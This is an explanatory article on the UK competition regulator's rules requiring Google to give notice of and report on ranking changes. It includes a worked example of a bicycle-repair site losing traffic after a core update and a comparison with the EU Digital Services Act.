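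### How much Google must disclose

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* describe what a notice should contain. For a change to policies or procedures, Google should describe the change, its purpose and, where possible, the types of publishers it may affect. For a change to key ranking criteria, Google should give the intended outcome but need not reveal any "proxy signals", the measurable stand-ins used to calculate the scores. For example, Google might have to announce that it wants to favor trustworthy repair advice, but not how it measures trustworthiness.

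Publishers must be able to understand how the change is likely to affect rankings, but only "so far as is reasonably foreseeable by Google". During the consultation, several publishers had asked for more, including enough detail to assess the likely impact on their businesses. Google replied that it should not have to identify specific publishers, and that many changes could affect every site. It said that naming publishers could reveal how it detects spam and lead to claims of defamation or discrimination, partly because of its "imperfect ability to predict all affected publishers".

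The CMA largely accepted this. In its draft, it had asked Google to describe the publishers a change might affect, but in the final version it asks only for types of publishers, where possible. A few businesses wanted three to six months' notice of major changes. The CMA chose 15 business days for changes like BERT, as Google had proposed, because extra time is of limited use to publishers who can't take any specific action. The two categories of material change also closely follow Google's proposal.

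### Disclosure and manipulation

Google's main objection to fuller disclosure is that it would help people cheat. PageRank, one of its best-known signals, scores a site by the number and quality of links from other sites, so some site owners buy links. Google uses further signals to catch them, and argues that if it published those too, spam sites would overrun its results.

The made-up formula for pages C and D shows why this is a problem. Page D had 10 links and ranked just behind page C. Anyone who knew the formula and both pages' signals could calculate that four more links would put D ahead. An honest owner could use this to see how close the page is to moving up, but a dishonest owner could also use it to work out how many links to buy.

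Secrecy protects a ranker less if attackers can test it. CORE, the automated search for persuasive product text, worked best when it could query its target, and it did not need the target's formula. The argument that disclosure would help people cheat applies to publishing a ranker's details, not to showing them to a regulator in confidence.

Google also argued for limiting disclosure because competitors could copy its work and because it uses so many changing algorithms that a detailed account would be impractical. The CMA lets Google leave out commercial information if releasing it might significantly harm the company's legitimate interests, but Google must then tell the CMA what it left out and why. The CMA does not require this for information that Google leaves out to prevent manipulation, although it can use its legal powers to request that information.

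### What Google must report

The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to submit a first report on January 17, 2027, a second six months later, and yearly reports after that. For each material change, Google must describe its purpose, explain how it classified the change, and state when it gave notice and when the change reached the UK. It must also give the largest share of UK search traffic that it used for testing before launch.

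Google must also describe the changes it decided were not material and give its reasons in general terms. This should help the CMA notice if Google too readily classifies large changes as minor or unexplainable. But Google launches thousands of changes a year, so the CMA may not be able to identify the important ones from short descriptions.

The reports don't have to compare what Google said a change would do with what then happened to rankings. They could therefore show that every notice was on time without showing whether any notice helped publishers predict the effects.

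The CMA originally considered having a third party carry out an initial audit of Google's compliance. Google objected that training an outsider in its procedures would take resources away from improving search, and offered to conduct the audit itself under the CMA's supervision. The CMA dropped the independent audit and asked Google for a plan explaining its internal policies, monitoring and oversight. The CMA can still demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation if it has concerns.

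### Google's ranking hub

On November 24, 2026, Google opened a ranking hub on Search Central, its website for site owners. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (2026), the hub explains which changes Google will announce, where it will announce them, and how owners can respond. In the ranking principles published there, Google says it evaluates web pages, AI Overviews, images and videos by the same criteria, and adjusts rankings by hand only to meet legal obligations or enforce its content policies. Two other pages cover how AI features choose and link to sources and how owners can control the use of their content.

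Much of this adds to material Google had already published. Google's *Annex 3* (2026) lists its earlier guides, videos and blogs, and its guidelines for human raters, which now exceed 180 pages. An owner can learn from these sources what Google wants to reward, but not how its systems will score a particular page.

The advance notices are newer. On the day the hub opened, Google announced that it would release a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, sometime in December. Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces December 2026 Core Update Ahead Of Rollout* (2026) reports that the update will improve how Google understands and ranks relevant content, including for longer and more complex questions, as well as personalized results. When Google announced its three earlier core updates in 2026, it did not say what they focused on.

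*Google zapowiada z wyprzedzeniem grudniową aktualizację wyszukiwarki* (2026) recounts that a year earlier, John Mueller of Google had said the company could not announce a fixed date for a core update, because nobody could be sure that the changes would be ready on a given day. The new notice names only a month. Search Engine Roundtable's *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) still listed the update as upcoming. The CMA's minimum notice of fifteen business days, counted from November 24, ends on December 15, so a rollout in the second half of December would meet it.

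Google says these announcements give owners "predictability and time to prepare". They help owners predict when rankings may move and, roughly, for which searches. But "multiple improvements" to the ranking of "relevant content" could describe almost any core update, and owners can't tell from that description whether to expect more visitors or fewer.

### A site that loses half its visitors

Suppose weekly visits from Google to a British website with bicycle repair guides fall from 10,000 to 5,000 after a core update. The owner had at least three weeks' warning of the update. Google advises waiting a full week after the rollout ends before comparing traffic. The owner can then check in Search Console, Google's free reporting tool, how often the site appeared in results and how often people clicked.

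| | Appearances per week | Clicks per 100 appearances | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| After, if the site appears as often but gets fewer clicks | 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| After, if the site appears less often | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

In the middle row, the guides may have dropped in the results, or searchers may have found their answer in an AI Overview above them. In the last row, Google may have stopped showing the guides for some queries, or fewer people may be repairing bicycles in winter. The owner can narrow down the cause by checking individual queries and average positions, but won't find out why the ranker now places another page higher.

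The owner can send Google feedback through Search Console, listing the affected queries and the pages that now rank above the site. Google's engineers use this feedback to look for general problems and won't change a single page's ranking because of it. The CMA also excludes complaints that are only about one site's fall relative to another. For a complaint to qualify, the owner would have to argue that the update was harming a UK market, perhaps by pushing out most independent repair guides, in a way that the update's stated purpose doesn't explain.

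If at least 50 publishers send feedback about the update within 30 business days of the end of the rollout, Google must pass the details to the CMA within another 15 business days. If the rollout takes two weeks, the CMA might not get them until 11 weeks after the update began. The CMA would then decide whether to discuss remedies with Google. It can also raise a change on its own initiative.

The owner would have stronger rights if a Google employee had penalized the site by hand. Google should normally answer a request to reconsider such a penalty within 14 business days. If an employee had removed the whole site from the index, the owner could also use an outside dispute process. A core update changes rankings automatically, so neither right would apply here.

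The CMA could check whether Google announced the update on time and described its purpose accurately. It could demand internal test results and ask whether the site's business dealings with Google had affected its rankings. It could probably also have Google rerun the queries where the site lost ranking on the old and new versions and compare the signals. That might show that a neural network's relevance score had caused the drop, but not what it was about the guides that had lowered the score.

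Before the launch, Google could have estimated the loss by running both versions on past searches. A random sample of 1,000 searches in which the site had appeared would be enough to estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, the share in which it lost its place. The CMA doesn't require such a test, and if Google shared the results with site owners, spammers could use them to learn which tricks the new version catches. The test would also measure the new version's rankings on old searches rather than predict them. Nobody could have used a description of the update to predict how a guide would rank for a question that no one had typed yet, or which rewording would have saved it.

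### Checking Google from outside

Researchers could look for an update's wider effects by recording the results of thousands of queries before and after it. This requires automated searches, which Google tries to prevent. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, a company that collects search results automatically, as Search Engine Roundtable's *January 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) noted.

Google may also return unreliable results to such tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ends Spam Update, Shares Crawl Timing Ranges* (2026) reports that, starting on September 26, 2026, rank trackers recorded sudden changes that people using Google didn't see. SEOmonitor, a rank-tracking company, attributed them to incomplete and inaccurate data that Google had returned to automated tools. If an update changed 10% of results and bad data independently affected 10%, a tracker would record changes in about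 19%, and its data wouldn't show which were real. Browser extensions that record what volunteers see avoid this problem but cover far fewer queries.

These limits also have a legitimate purpose, since they hinder manipulators. A regulator could resolve the conflict by exempting approved researchers from the limits.

The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to explain, in plain language, the main factors their recommender systems use and why some count more than others. The largest platforms and search engines, including Google Search, must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year, a duty that began for Google Search in 2023. Since October 29, 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million,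 partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The European rules give outsiders more access than the UK's do, but they are mainly for studying large-scale harm. A researcher might use them to find out whether a ranker promotes false medical advice across many searches. A single repair site's loss of visitors would probably not qualify, and the auditors don't have to tell its owner how the next update will affect the site.
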